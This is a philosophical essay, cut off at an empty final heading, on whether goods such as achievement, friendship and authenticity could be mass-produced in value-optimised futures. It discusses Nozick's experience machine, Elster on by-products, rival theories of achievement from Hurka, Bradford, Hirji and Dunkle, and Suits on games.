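# Can achievement, friendship and authenticity be mass-produced? The limits of optimized futures

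## What would it mean for a good to resist mass production?

An optimized future is one arranged to contain as much value as possible, by some measure. Philosophers and researchers who think about the very long run discuss such futures because a civilisation that spread beyond Earth could command enormous resources, and they want to know how it could best use them. One common answer resembles a production plan. A planner chooses a measure of value, looks for whatever scores highest on it per unit of resources, and makes as much of that as the resources allow.

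The plan looks easiest to follow when the valuable thing is a feeling, such as pleasure. Many philosophers think a good life also contains other things, and achievement, friendship and authenticity fit the plan less obviously. Achievement seems to need difficulty, and friendship seems to need particular people. Authenticity, which means living by one's own wants and values, seems to need a life that nobody else has scripted. Whether a planner could mass-produce these goods depends on what the plan requires and what features of a good would make it fail.

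### The production plan

*Better Futures*, published by the research organisation Forethought in 2025, considers "linear" views of value, on which the most value a civilisation could achieve grows in proportion to the resources it controls. About 20 billion galaxies lie within humanity's possible reach. On these views, an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would therefore achieve one 20-billionth of the value of the best feasible future, assuming that nobody put the other galaxies to very good use.

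On linear views, value is also separable. If one divides the universe into parcels of resources, each parcel adds its own value to the total, whatever the other parcels contain. Some arrangement yields more value per unit of resources than any other, so the total rises whenever that arrangement replaces something else in a parcel. A planner who follows this reasoning repeats the same arrangement everywhere. Forethought leaves open whether it would occupy a planet for an epoch, be a brief experience of bliss on a computer the size of a sugar cube, or be something else.

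Forethought presents this as a consequence of linear views, to show how few possible futures would be near-best if such views were true. The reasoning also holds if pleasure is not the only good. Forethought suggests that the best possible friendships, loves and artistic achievements might also far exceed anything people know today, and a planner could in principle search for those too.

The limiting case of the plan is hedonium, matter organised to produce the most pleasure per unit of resources. According to *Hedonium*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, Carl Shulman introduced the term in a 2012 essay. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) describes how an AI that valued only pleasure might make it. The AI would run digital minds in a state of euphoria and leave out every faculty that pleasure does not require, such as memory, sensory perception, executive function and language.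 It might replace repeated computations with a lookup table, or let many minds share most of their machinery. If only pleasure counts, these changes lose nothing of value, but they remove most of what a person uses to keep a friend or finish a hard piece of work.

The philosopher William MacAskill explains in Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026) why the plan may one day be possible. If computers could host minds, a civilisation could search for the design of mind that produces the most welfare from given resources, then copy it exactly. The outcome would be a monoculture, a world made up almost entirely of copies of one or a few lives or experiences. MacAskill argues formally that most standard theories recommend this outcome, and he regards that as a fault in them.

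### What the planner counts

Before producing anything, a planner has to decide which things are valuable. A thing has intrinsic value when it is good for its own sake, unlike money, which is good only for what it can bring. Monists about value think that, at the most basic level, only one kind of thing has intrinsic value, and hedonists think that it is pleasure. Pluralists think that several kinds of thing have it. *Monism and Pluralism about Value* (Heathwood 2015) collects several pluralist lists. James Griffin's list of accomplishment, autonomy, understanding, enjoyment and deep personal relations comes close to naming achievement, friendship and authenticity, the three goods that are hard to mass-produce.

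A monist about value can still call friendship good. A hedonist, for example, will say that friends are good because of the pleasure they bring, but should then accept anything that brings the same pleasure more easily. Pluralists think that this exchange loses something. G. E. Moore argued for this in 1912, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) recounts. He pointed out that hedonism implies that a world with only pleasure is better than a world with slightly less pleasure that also contains knowledge, love, the enjoyment of beauty and moral qualities, and he found this absurd.

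The total view concerns a separate question, how to combine the wellbeing of many lives into a judgment about a whole world. *Population Ethics*, a chapter of an online textbook on utilitarianism, gives the usual definition, that one outcome is better than another if and only if it contains more total wellbeing. Some rival theories use average wellbeing instead, or count only wellbeing above a certain threshold. The total view doesn't specify what wellbeing is. In Derek Parfit's formulation, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion*, the best outcome is the one with the greatest quantity of "whatever makes life worth living".

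Hedonism combined with the total view recommends hedonium. Replacing hedonism with pluralism changes the product, perhaps to a life with a superb mixture of friendship, accomplishment and enjoyment, but the planner would still look for the most efficient life of that sort and repeat it. The plan might be stopped by a more radical pluralism that Heathwood describes, on which each good is valuable in its own way, so that more of one good cannot always make up for the loss of another. A planner who accepted this would have no single scale for picking the best life. But Heathwood also raises the doubt that if all these goods make a life better, they may share a common unit of value.

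### Nozick's three machines

The best-known argument that pleasure is not enough is *The Experience Machine*, a short passage in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* by the American philosopher Robert Nozick (1974). Nozick asked readers to imagine a device that could give a person any experience. The user floats in a tank with electrodes attached to the brain and feels as if they are writing a great novel or making a friend. Users choose two years of experiences at a time from a large library, come out briefly to choose the next two, and believe while inside that everything is really happening. Nozick assumed, without surveying anyone, that people would refuse to plug in for life. He inferred that something matters to them besides how their lives feel from the inside.

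Nozick gave three reasons why people would refuse to enter the experience machine. First, they want to do certain things, and often want the experience of doing them only because they want to do them. Second, they want to be a certain sort of person, but someone who has spent years in the tank is neither brave nor cowardly, neither kind nor unkind. Third, the machine limits its user to a world no deeper than people can construct.

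Nozick then imagined other machines to provide what the experience machine lacks. The transformation machine satisfies the wish to be a certain way by turning its users into whatever sort of person they want to be, so long as they remain themselves. Yet Nozick thought nobody would use it to become admirable and then go straight into the experience machine, and he concluded that something matters beyond a person's experiences and character. Perhaps people want to make a difference in the world. The result machine provides this too, by producing any result the user would have produced.

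Someone with access to all these machines could have every experience, quality of character and effect on the world that they wanted. Nozick was most disturbed that the machines would be living people's lives for them. He suggested that people want to live their lives themselves, in contact with reality, and stressed that "live" is an active verb.

Philosophers disagree about how much this establishes. *What we learn from the experience machine* (2011) compares the four-paragraph passage to a Rorschach test because readers have found such different arguments in it. Crisp, in *Hedonism, the Experience Machine, and Virtual Reality*, calls the machine a distraction. He imagines a better one, which places all its users in a single virtual world where they make choices, form relationships and face real obstacles. Climbing a virtual Kilimanjaro takes the same planning, skill and decisions as climbing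 the mountain in Tanzania. Crisp thinks the complaint against hedonism is simply that it leaves out goods other than pleasure, many of which may be available in a virtual world.

Nozick partly anticipated this in a 1989 restatement, where he considered a machine that gives everyone coordinated pieces of the same illusion. He found it less objectionable than the original tank, but still objectionable, because people want their shared world to be real. But Crisp's example separates two features of the original tank, which withholds reality from its users and also does everything for them. Crisp's virtual world has at most the first feature, and the second seems more damaging to achievement.

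A production plan also differs from Nozick's offer in that it mostly creates new lives. Nozick addressed people who would have to leave the lives they already had, and he called plugging in a kind of suicide. That objection does not apply to new lives, since nobody abandons a family or a half-finished novel to become hedonium. The claim about activity still applies, because a life that something else conducts on a person's behalf lacks whatever value there is in conducting it oneself.

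### Goods that slip away when people aim at them

The trouble with Nozick's tank is that the user contributes nothing, but the Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster described cases in which the person's own effort is the problem. *States that are essentially by-products*, a chapter of his book *Sour Grapes* (1983), discusses mental and social states that can come about only as by-products of actions people take for other ends. Trying to bring such a state about prevents it. For example, a dinner guest who resolves to be spontaneous is carrying out a plan, and so is not being spontaneous. An earlier article of the same title (1981) put sincerity and authenticity in the same class. Elster wrote that a diarist who hopes posterity will admire his unrivalled sincerity is as confused as someone who wants to be famous for giving anonymously.

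The idea also applies to shared activities. *The Market and the Forum* (Elster, 1986) argued that political work can be deeply satisfying, but only to people who are trying to achieve something other than their own satisfaction. The Chartists, who campaigned for political reform in nineteenth-century Britain, gained self-respect from their struggle because they believed they might win. Similarly, a chess player cannot set aside winning and play for elegance alone, because elegance in chess is a way of winning.

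A state that people cannot reach by aiming at it may still be one that somebody can cause, so Elster's argument does not show that authenticity is beyond any planner's reach. Elster himself considered it an important objection that technologies might produce such states indirectly. He also allowed that the framers of a constitution may secretly have its good effects on citizens in mind, although they cannot coherently give those effects as their public reason. Similarly, a parent who wants a child to become absorbed in play leaves out a box of bricks rather than ordering the child to be absorbed.

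The political philosopher Brian Barry, who reviewed *Sour Grapes* in the London Review of Books, thought that Elster had overstated even the psychological obstacle. Elster had claimed that jury service would stop teaching jurors civic spirit if they believed that this was its main purpose. Barry replied that jurors must take the verdict seriously, but can do so while believing that the main reason for it is what they will learn. He argued that people manage themselves this way all the time when they deliberately seek out or avoid upsetting experiences. His reply is convincing about education but less so about spontaneity, because attention to the goal of being spontaneous spoils it. A planner who arranges the surroundings and leaves people to pursue something else may avoid the difficulty in both cases.

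### Four questions

Nozick and Elster point to different ways a good might resist a planner. The production plan adds two more because it relies on repetition. Separating these four ways under the headings of delivery, design, copying and scaling makes it easier to compare goods, but does not imply a theory of value.

Delivery concerns whether someone can receive a good without doing part of the work themselves. A friend can give someone a completed crossword, but not the solving of it. Nozick's machines raise this question in its purest form. The plan may still succeed when a good fails this test, because a planner who can create whole people can create people who will do their part. The planner then has to supply the conditions for the good and leave the rest to them.

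Whether a good survives design depends on what changes when somebody arranges for it to occur. If a stage manager holds up a sign telling the audience to clap, the applause may be just as loud, but it no longer shows that the audience liked the performance. The exchange between Elster and Barry suggests that it can matter whether the designer is the recipient or someone else, and whether the recipient knows about the design.

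Suppose a woman loses her wedding ring and a jeweller makes another that nobody could tell from it. The new ring is a duplicate, a distinct object with the same qualities, and the couple may still feel that the ring they exchanged at their wedding is gone. This is the copying question, and it has two sides. The jeweller's ring may fail as a replacement for this couple yet serve another couple perfectly well at their own wedding. The plan needs the kind of good to be repeatable, but it does not obviously need each instance to be replaceable for the person who has it.

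The last question is whether doubling the amount of a good doubles its value. Curing two people's headaches is plausibly about twice as good as curing one, but MacAskill observes that reaching the South Pole for the first time seems a more valuable achievement than reaching it for the thousandth. The question concerns value for its own sake, so Forethought rightly sets aside the fact that a second umbrella is of little use to someone who already owns one. Kraut (2024) restates an extreme case from the philosopher J. M. E. McTaggart, in which an oyster-like creature feels no pain and only the mildest pleasure but lives for a very long time. If its pleasure simply adds up, after some thousands of years the creature has had more wellbeing than the best human life of ordinary length contains. Anyone who rejects that result has to deny either that each further year of mild pleasure adds as much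 as the one before, or that enough mild pleasure can outweigh the goods of a rich human life.

A single good can pass some of these tests and fail others. Solving a crossword fails on delivery because one person cannot give it to another. It does well on design, because every crossword has a setter and solvers think no less of their success for that. It also does well on copying, because a newspaper prints the same grid for thousands of readers and each still has to solve it. People who agree about all this could still reasonably disagree about whether ten thousand solutions to one grid are worth ten thousand times as much as one.

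## What makes an achievement valuable?

Solving a crossword is a small achievement, composing a symphony is a great one, and tying a shoelace is usually not an achievement. To achieve something, as the term is used here, is to reach a goal through one's own difficult activity and not by accident. Philosophers who think achievements are good for their own sake have to explain why some are better than others. Thomas Hurka and Gwen Bradford give two of the fullest explanations. Both draw on perfectionism, the view that developing and exercising characteristic human capacities well is good in itself, and both connect an achievement's value with its difficulty. They disagree about what difficulty is, and this affects what a planner would have to supply.

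### Achievement as the counterpart of knowledge

In his half of Hurka and Tasioulas's *Games and the Good*, Hurka starts from Nozick's experience machine and argues that life inside it lacks two goods. The users have no knowledge of their surroundings, because their beliefs about where they are and what they are doing are false, and they have no achievements, because they never reach any goals. Hurka regards knowledge and achievement as forms of a more general good, "rational connection to reality".

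Knowledge and achievement are each a match between a mind and the world that does not depend on luck. A person who knows something has a true belief and evidence that made it likely to be true. A person who achieves something has changed the world to fit a goal and had good reason to believe that they would succeed. Hurka (2024) made this parallel the central theme of a lecture series in Oxford. According to a University of Oxford report, he still treats the two as separate goods because the explanation runs in opposite directions. The way the world is explains why a person's belief is justified when they know something, whereas a person's competence explains why the world turned out as it did when they achieve something.

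Hurka judges achievements by how a person's goals fit together, whereas an Aristotelian might judge them by how good the goals are. Suppose a director wants to stage a play. She has to prepare the cast and build the set, and each of those tasks requires two smaller ones, such as teaching the actors their lines and rehearsing their movements. She therefore has seven goals on three levels. Hurka gives each goal that a person reaches without relying on luck one unit of value, plus one unit for every other goal the person reached as a means to it.

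| Level | Goals | Units for each goal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 1 | 1 + 6 = 7 | 7 |
| Middle | 2 | 1 + 2 = 3 | 6 |
| Bottom | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Whole hierarchy | 7 | | 17 |

Someone who reached seven unconnected goals would score only 7. Hurka calls the numbers artificial, but they illustrate how organising goals can add value that the separate goals lack. The added value grows as more goals are connected. Two separate productions of this kind, with seven goals each, would score 34, but if the director made both means to one further goal, such as opening a festival, the fifteen goals together would score 49.

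The model also explains why valuable achievements tend to be difficult. A larger hierarchy has more crucial steps that can go wrong, and keeping track of them all takes more skill. Hurka suggests giving extra value to hierarchies that contain different kinds of goal, to precise goals, and to goals that extend over more time or more objects, all of which also make an activity harder. He also suggests that achievements made up only of repetitive goals may have no significant value.

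If the director does everything well but a storm closes the theatre on opening night, she misses her top goal, so she loses its 7 units and keeps the other 10. Success therefore matters in Hurka's model, but the content of the goal doesn't affect the score. He does think that a good result adds further value. Derek Parfit imagined a person who spends a lifetime working to preserve Venice, and Hurka agrees that this person's activities are better in themselves if the city survives because of them. For the same reason, he thinks people should admire Nelson Mandela more than the chess champion Garry Kasparov. But an achievement with a trivial goal can still be valuable if reaching the goal takes a complex series of steps.

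Hurka admits that his model leaves out brute strength. A weightlifter needs technique, which the model's hierarchy can represent, but may also beat a rival with better technique by being stronger. Hurka is unsure why people value physical difficulty in weightlifting and boxing but not in a pie-eating contest.

### Bradford on effort and the will

Bradford, a former student of Hurka's, put effort at the centre of her account in her book *Achievement* (2015). In *Featured Philosop-her*, her essay on the book, she explains that every achievement consists of a process that leads to a product. The product may be a separate thing, such as a novel, or the activity itself, such as a musical performance. The process must be difficult, and the person must bring about the product competently.

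Bradford rejects what she calls the simple product view, that an achievement is valuable because its product is valuable, as a cure for cancer would be. Being at the top of Everest has no great value in itself, and a helicopter passenger could get there too, yet only the climber has achieved much. A defender of the view might reply that the valuable product is the climb rather than being at the summit. Bradford then asks what makes the climb valuable, and thinks that any plausible answer, such as the tenacity or courage it takes, will come back to difficulty.

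Bradford also compares two novelists, Smith and Jones, whose books are equally good. Smith has the usual mixture of productive days and writer's block. Jones suffers from depression, and while he is writing the book his house burns down, his dog dies and his wife leaves him (Hassan 2015, *Gwen Bradford, Achievement*). Bradford thinks Jones's achievement is clearly better. Since the books are equally good, the difference must come from the process. In an interview for the Prindle Institute, *Achievement Matters with Gwen Bradford* (2017), she said that, other things being equal, the more difficult an achievement is, the better it is.

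Bradford defines difficulty as the need for intense effort. Mild effort does not count, however long it lasts. Otherwise, hours of undemanding activity could add up to something more difficult than a short, gruelling task, much as McTaggart's oyster-like creature could accumulate more wellbeing than a human being. She also sets the threshold separately for each type of activity, so a board game needs less intense effort than a marathon to count as difficult. Von Kriegstein (2016), in *Review of Gwen Bradford*, finds this odd because one activity belongs to many types, so whether it is an achievement would depend on how somebody chooses to classify it.

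On this account, complexity is only a common cause of difficulty. Conversation in one's native language is very complex but easy, while holding a heavy rock overhead for several minutes is simple but difficult. Both examples are awkward for Hurka. Fluent speech involves a rich hierarchy of precise and varied goals, at least if speakers can be said to have a goal for each phrase, but people don't congratulate adults on it. Holding up the rock involves brute physical difficulty, which his model leaves out.

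Competence is, roughly, knowing what one is doing. In *Failure*, Bradford imagines a man who has never played golf. He takes a wild swing while facing the wrong way, and a bird catches the ball and drops it into the hole. He has not achieved a hole-in-one. But Bradford allows that an achievement can involve a good deal of luck, as the discovery of penicillin did. She asks only that the person understand enough of what they are doing to deserve credit for the result.

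Perfectionism explains why these features are valuable. Competence exercises a person's rationality, and effort exercises the will, which Bradford considers as characteristic of human beings as rationality. When both work towards one outcome, they form an organic unity, a whole with more value than its parts would have separately. In *Problems for Perfectionism*, Bradford (2016) asks why exercising human capacities should be good at all, which she calls the deep problem. She replies that every theory of wellbeing needs a similar explanation for whatever it treats as basic.

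In *Perfection and Success*, von Kriegstein points out that bad luck can defeat an excellent plan even when the planner has exercised reason and will to the full. If only the exercise of these capacities counts, it is hard to see why success is better than failure. Bradford accepts that a difficult and competent attempt can be an achievement even if it fails. But she adds in *Failure* that practical rationality has the function of attaining ends, so success fulfils that function and has further value. This brings her closer to Hurka, whose director loses 7 units in the storm. Von Kriegstein objects to such repairs. Perfectionists often defend their theory by how well it explains the goods that people already recognise, and he argues that this fit gives the theory no independent support if they keep adjusting it until it fits.

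### Laundry, clumsiness, virtuosity and theft

Scrubbing all one's clothes on a washboard is gruelling, and pointless for anyone who owns a washing machine, but Bradford accepts that it would be an achievement. She compares it to hobbies such as baking bread or brewing beer, which people take up even when they could easily buy something better. She thinks people rarely have good reason to wash by hand because they have more valuable achievements to pursue. Hurka can give a simpler explanation, which is that scrubbing one shirt after another is repetitive and so has little value. His explanation also seems to fit the hobbies better, because bakers and brewers usually want to develop a skill, and many would lose interest if the hobby offered only hard work.

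Bradford's view is harder to accept when someone adds the difficulty on purpose. Philosophical Disquisitions' *The Intrinsic Value of Achievements* (2017) considers a researcher who refuses all funding, ignores earlier studies, and so takes several extra years to cure cancer. Bradford would say that the harder route makes the achievement better, but that the patients who suffer in the meantime matter far more. This seems right about what the researcher should do, but it is less convincing about the achievement itself, since many people would not think the delay made it any better.

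Clumsiness can also increase effort. A hiker who misreads her map might take fourteen hours to reach a hut that she could have reached in six. Her mistakes make the walk more difficult but less competent, so on Bradford's account they both add to its value and subtract from it, and the net effect depends on how much weight difficulty and competence each have. For Hurka the detours add nothing, because they were not means to reaching the hut. But his bare count of goals can go wrong too. The Philosophical Disquisitions post describes how its writer solved mathematics problems by brute force while a friend found short, elegant solutions, which the writer considered the greater achievement. Brute force may involve more steps, so Hurka would have to reply that the additional steps are repetitive, or that the friend's solutions connected more varied ideas.

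The virtuoso presents the opposite problem. The violinist Jascha Heifetz plays Paganini's notoriously difficult caprices without effort. Bradford concludes that the performance is not an achievement for Heifetz, although becoming so good may have been one. She allows calling it an achievement in a looser sense, because it would be difficult for most talented violinists. Von Kriegstein rejects this compromise in *On Being Difficult* (2019), arguing that only Heifetz gave the performance, so if it is not an achievement for him, it is not an achievement at all.

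Von Kriegstein makes a similar point about the footballer Lionel Messi. Some player in the lower leagues has probably trained as hard as Messi and tries as hard in every match, but remains mediocre. That player surely achieves less. Von Kriegstein thinks effort is one kind of difficulty and a low probability of success is another. Hurka's account handles the virtuoso more easily, because a performance can require precision and an intricate series of means whether or not it feels hard to the performer.

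A brilliantly executed art theft looks like an achievement, and Bradford thinks it is one. She sees no way to exclude the worst crimes without also excluding smaller misdeeds, so she accepts that even an atrocity may count. Calling something an achievement, however, leaves open how good or bad it is. According to von Kriegstein's review, she rejects as "schoolmarmish" the suggestion that an achievement has value only if its product is not bad, since this would strip an elaborate practical joke of all its value as an achievement. She proposes instead that the difficult process keeps its positive value and the bad product keeps its negative value, while their combination is bad in a further way. Von Kriegstein replies that a sufficiently impressive crime could still be good overall, which is the result Bradford hoped to avoid. Hurka's simpler fallback, for anyone who thinks difficulty cannot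 improve genocide in any respect, is that difficulty adds value only to activities with good or neutral aims.

### Two poets

The philosopher Sukaina Hirji thinks Bradford's trouble with the virtuoso has a deeper cause. Her paper *Not Always Worth the Effort* (2018) adapts a story from Virginia Woolf about two equally gifted siblings in Elizabethan England. William goes to school and then to London, where he is free to write, and he produces lasting masterpieces. Judith does household chores, is forced to marry, and writes middling sonnets on scraps of paper when she can.

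If Judith had to struggle harder than William, Bradford's account implies that her achievement has more essential value, which is its value as an achievement, apart from the worth of its product. It also implies that her achievement would have had less essential value if she had faced fewer obstacles and written much better poems. Hirji finds this hard to believe. The injustice seems tragic partly because it kept Judith from achieving what she could have.

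Bradford can reply that William's poems make his achievement greater overall, because a product's value counts for something even though it is not essential. She can add that people's intuitions do not reliably separate essential value from other kinds, and that it was remarkable that Judith wrote anything.

Hirji therefore changes the story so that both siblings exert the same effort. William's goes into drafting and revising, while much of Judith's goes into finding time to write and convincing herself that she is allowed to. Even if the two achievements are equally valuable, William's is creative and Judith's is largely psychological. Bradford's measure of effort does not capture this difference. Hassan had already distinguished difficulty that belongs to a task, such as the weight that weightlifters add to the bar when they want a greater challenge, from difficulty that merely gets in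 its way, such as numb fingers.

Hirji's solution is to recognise more capacities. On her account, an achievement is a process that competently causes a product and tests the limit of one of the person's capacities. These plausibly include practical and theoretical reason, creativity, physical ability and the will. Testing a limit often takes great effort, but not always. A violinist who has practised a very difficult piece for months may show the perfection of her skill by playing it with ease. Bradford could reply that the years of training were the achievement. But Hirji thinks that a violinist who completes her training and then injures her wrist just before the concert achieves less than she would have by playing.

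This view gives sensible results for the virtuoso and for Judith, who achieves a great deal through force of will but little as a poet. As Hirji acknowledges, though, it often gives no single answer about whose achievement is greater. She thinks this matches how people judge such cases, and it probably does. But a planner seeking the most valuable achievement per unit of resources would need a single scale, which this view doesn't provide.

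### Difficulty as competition

In *The Competition Account of Achievement-Value*, Ian Dunkle (2019) keeps the claim that difficulty alone makes achievements valuable, but measures difficulty by other people's effort. On his account, a task's difficulty depends on how hard an average competitor would have to work to do it, compared with the effort that an average task of that type demands. Suppose the average treasure hunter takes a month to find an ordinary buried treasure, but would need a year of equally hard work to find a particular one. Whoever finds that one has done something difficult, however little effort it took them.

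The virtuoso is no problem for Dunkle's account, since most violinists would struggle with the caprices. Pointless suffering also adds no value on this account. Dunkle imagines a writer who injects capsaicin, the substance that makes chillies burn, before working on an essay. Bradford can reply that pain usually makes people less competent, and that other things matter besides achievement. But if the writer works just as competently in pain, Bradford has to say that the injection improved the achievement. For Dunkle, the injection makes no difference unless most writers do the same. If they did, the standard for everyone would change, which he accepts because the arbitrary rules of baseball affect the value of a good hit in the same way.

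Dunkle's treatment of luck is more controversial. Suppose that someone follows a dowsing rod through a desert and stumbles on a treasure. Bradford denies that this is a valuable achievement, because the search was incompetent. Dunkle agrees that the wasted effort adds nothing, but holds that the discovery was a valuable achievement if the treasure was hard to find. He supports this with the example of a treasure hunter who searches a vast area of the Pacific by the best available methods and succeeds against the odds. That example does not decide between the two views, because Bradford can count the ocean search as competent, as Dunkle admits. They disagree about success that owes nothing to competence, and there Bradford's answer seems better, because calling a windfall an achievement disconnects the word from what a person does.

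Dunkle's best case against Bradford is Helga, an established painter with a pleasant daily routine. One year, with unusually little effort, she paints a picture that starts a new movement. If a valuable achievement requires effort, the picture is not one for her. Bradford could say that the real achievement was becoming an artist who can paint like this. Dunkle responds by adding Liam, who has developed the same habits and works just as methodically but produces nothing original that year. Helga seems to have achieved more. Bradford might explain the difference by the value of Helga's painting, as she does with William's poems, but she would then be relying on the product in the sort of case that people regard as a model achievement.

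Personal struggle is the hardest thing for Dunkle to explain. The jazz guitarist Django Reinhardt lost the use of two fingers on his fretting hand and had to learn to play again. For Dunkle, his music was as great an achievement as it would have been from a guitarist with four working fingers, but no greater, and relearning to play was a separate activity with a much smaller class of competitors. This is plausible, but it makes the individual's circumstances matter again, because they determine the comparison class. If a class can be narrow enough to fit Reinhardt's injury, Dunkle needs a principle that prevents it from being narrowed to suit any individual.

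### What a planner could hand over

On all of these accounts, no one can give a finished achievement to a passive recipient. On Hurka's scoring, help can reduce the value of what a person achieves. Suppose assistants complete the four bottom-level tasks in the director's production, and only the goals she reaches herself count. Her two middle-level goals now score 1 unit each and the top goal scores 3, so her total falls from 17 to 5. If the assistants stage the whole play, she has achieved nothing, although the audience sees the same performance. But help can also let a director achieve more. If she no longer has to sew costumes, she may have time for a more ambitious production, with a larger hierarchy of goals that she reaches herself.

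Nobody can exert effort on another person's behalf, but a planner can still provide the conditions for achievement. The accounts differ over how much that involves, and Bradford's requires little. On her account, people with modest talents and few resources can achieve as much essential value as anyone, provided that they understand what they are doing and try hard enough. The planner would need to supply people capable of sustained effort and something difficult for them to do. Games might provide the difficulty, since Bernard Suits defined playing a game as a voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles.

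Hirji's account requires more, but a planner could still provide most of it. Judith needed schooling, free time and the confidence that her writing mattered. A planner could have arranged the first two and encouraged the third, and Judith would still have had to write the poems herself. Harder obstacles alone would have exercised her will but left her talent undeveloped.

On Dunkle's account, giving everyone the same excellent conditions could reduce the value of their achievements. If a planner filled a world with copies of one superb violinist, all playing equally demanding pieces, none would outdo the others. Dunkle counts past performers as competitors, so the earliest copies could still achieve something valuable by outdoing less gifted players. But as the copies multiplied, the average competitor would become more like them, and each new performance would be less valuable. Hurka's and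 Bradford's accounts don't have this consequence, because neither makes the value of one person's achievement depend on how well everyone else can play.

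## Can difficulty be supplied by design, as games supply it?

People already create difficulty on purpose when they design games. Putting a ball into a hole is easy, but golf makes it hard enough to occupy someone for a lifetime, mostly by adding rules. If difficulty helps to make achievements valuable, a planner might mass-produce achievements by writing good rules and letting people play. Whether this would work depends on what players gain from games, and on whether they would still gain it in a world where nothing else needed doing.

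### Suits's definition

The philosopher Bernard Suits thought games could be defined. He disagreed with Ludwig Wittgenstein, who used "game" as his main example of a concept that nobody can define, because games share only loose family resemblances. Suits's book *The Grasshopper* (1978) defines playing a game by three elements, which Hurka illustrates with golf (Hurka and Tasioulas).

The prelusory goal is a result that people can describe and achieve without playing the game. In golf, the goal is to get the ball into the hole. The constitutive rules forbid the most efficient ways of reaching this goal. A golfer has to hit the ball with a club from wherever it lies, and may not carry it to the hole and drop it in. The lusory attitude is the player's willingness to accept these rules because they make the game possible. A farmer who harvests by hand because he cannot afford a machine also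 uses an inefficient method, but he is not playing a game, because he would gladly give that method up.

Not all games are hard. Rock, paper, scissors forbids players to wait and see what their opponent throws, but it is not difficult. Hurka therefore defends only the value of good games, which are challenging but not impossible. He also limits his claims to people who play at least partly for the game's own sake. A golfer who cares only about prize money is still playing golf by Suits's definition, because he accepts the rules in order to play, but he does not value the challenge itself.

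### A world with nothing left to do

In Aesop's fable, the grasshopper plays all summer while the ant works, and then has nothing to eat in winter. Suits takes the grasshopper's side by imagining a world without winter, where machines that respond to thought supply every material good, computers store all knowledge, and nobody has psychological troubles. He thought work had always tended to abolish itself. In a passage quoted in Ridge's *Games and the Good Life* (2021), Suits argues that prudent people give up good things only to get better ones, and would ideally never have to give up anything.

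The inhabitants of this utopia would do only what they value for its own sake, and Suits argues that this would be playing games, even when the activity is now work. One character builds houses by carpentry, although he could order them by telepathy, because carpentry requires more skill. His prelusory goal is a finished house, his rule forbids telepathy, and he accepts the rule because he wants to build. Yorke (2019), in *Bernard Suits' Utopia of Gameplay*, calls such activities games by default, to distinguish them from games by design, which are invented as games. Mending a sink or doing scientific research would also become games by default.

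Suits concludes that a life of playing games is the ideal of existence. But an activity can outlast the need for work without being the best thing in life, and games are not the only activity that would outlast it. Suits also thought that love and friendship would be very faint in a world where nothing of consequence happened, until games gave people something to share and admire in one another. This seems wrong about many relationships. Parents, for example, would presumably go on loving their child without games.

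Ridge concludes more cautiously from the story that games are an unusually resilient source of value, because they would still offer challenges after people had overcome disease and scarcity. A planner needs only this claim from Suits, but it does not explain what makes the challenges worth having.

### What players gain

Hurka rejects the claim that playing games is the supreme good, and thinks many other states and activities are comparably valuable. He finds two goods in playing games, difficulty and the love of difficulty for its own sake. He derives the value of the second from the general principle that it is good to love a good thing for the property that makes it good. Being pleased by another person's happiness is good for the same reason.

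Hurka thinks games are special because they show most clearly that a process can have value that does not come from its product. A ball in a hole is worth nothing in itself, so the value of getting it there must come from the complex means that the rules of golf require. This is a counterexample to Aristotle's view that when an activity aims at a product, the product is better than the activity.

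Tasioulas replies in his half of Hurka and Tasioulas that the primary good in games is play, not achievement. As Ridge recounts, he points to a pensioner's weekly bingo and to factory workers kicking a football around at lunchtime, neither of which has much to do with achievement. He also imagines a man named Joe, who spends his life counting the blades of grass on lawns. Joe's rules require him to count for twelve hours a day and fast every other day. He counts ten times as many lawns as an amateur would and remembers every total, but takes little pleasure in it. Tasioulas sees almost nothing of value here. He would see more if Joe counted for fun on a few free days a year, and more still if others joined in and held an annual festival. He infers that overcoming difficulty is valuable only when the activity has some other value to frame it, which in games is typically play.

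Joe's counting, like scrubbing laundry by hand, is a bigger problem for Bradford than for Hurka, who can dismiss it as repetitive. Ridge accepts that difficulty needs a framing value, but denies that this value must be play. A chess player who wins with a beautiful combination has achieved something valuable partly because of its beauty. A bored footballer who plays only for his salary may also achieve something valuable partly because it is beautiful. Sometimes the achievement comes first, and makes the player's enjoyment of the game more valuable than ordinary fun. Ridge calls this a "variable priority" view.

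He also observes that keen chess players rarely say they play to have achievements. They are more likely to mention the game's elegance or its challenge. A player who loses has still had the challenge, so a planner who supplies good games can provide challenge more reliably than success. But if Ridge and Tasioulas are right, obstacles are not enough, because people also have to find the game fun or beautiful, or value it in some other way.

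In *Freedom and the Value of Games*, Gingerich (2018) adds that games let people experience freedom, because nobody has to play and good games usually leave several reasonable moves open. Someone who knew checkers thoroughly might feel that each position left only one reasonable move, while a weaker player would see real choices. Games such as chess also let people see their decisions through to a clear result, whereas someone trying to save Venice may never know whether the city is safe.

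This is a problem for Suits, who feared that without games, boredom would drive people in his utopia to madness or suicide. If people played only to escape despair, games would no longer feel optional. A planner would do better to offer games alongside other worthwhile activities than to prescribe them as a treatment.

In *Games: Agency as Art* (2020), the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen compares games to works of art. He describes players who care intensely about winning while the game lasts, but only because they value the struggle. He argues that their main reward is aesthetic experience of their own activity. They may enjoy an elegant move or the process of finding it, and above all the harmony they feel when a challenge demands everything they can do.

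Hurka (2021), in *How Much Are Games Like Art?*, grants that players' aesthetic experiences of their own agency have value but doubts that they are the main point of playing. A runner who fights through exhaustion meets a serious challenge without doing anything especially elegant. A basketball player attempting a last-second shot needs to look at the rim, and would probably miss if he stopped to admire what he was doing. Hurka also notes that an easy climb can challenge a novice as fully as a hard one challenges an expert. If harmony between ability and challenge mattered most, neither climber would have a reason to improve, and a planner could simply keep everyone at the beginner level.

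Finally, Hurka puts Nguyen's player into Nozick's experience machine. The machine could reproduce all the aesthetic experiences of climbing without the user climbing anything. Nguyen could reply that the experiences must be accurate, as Gingerich requires of the experience of freedom. But then part of the value depends on actually making the climb, as Hurka maintains.

### Can anyone know what the games would be?

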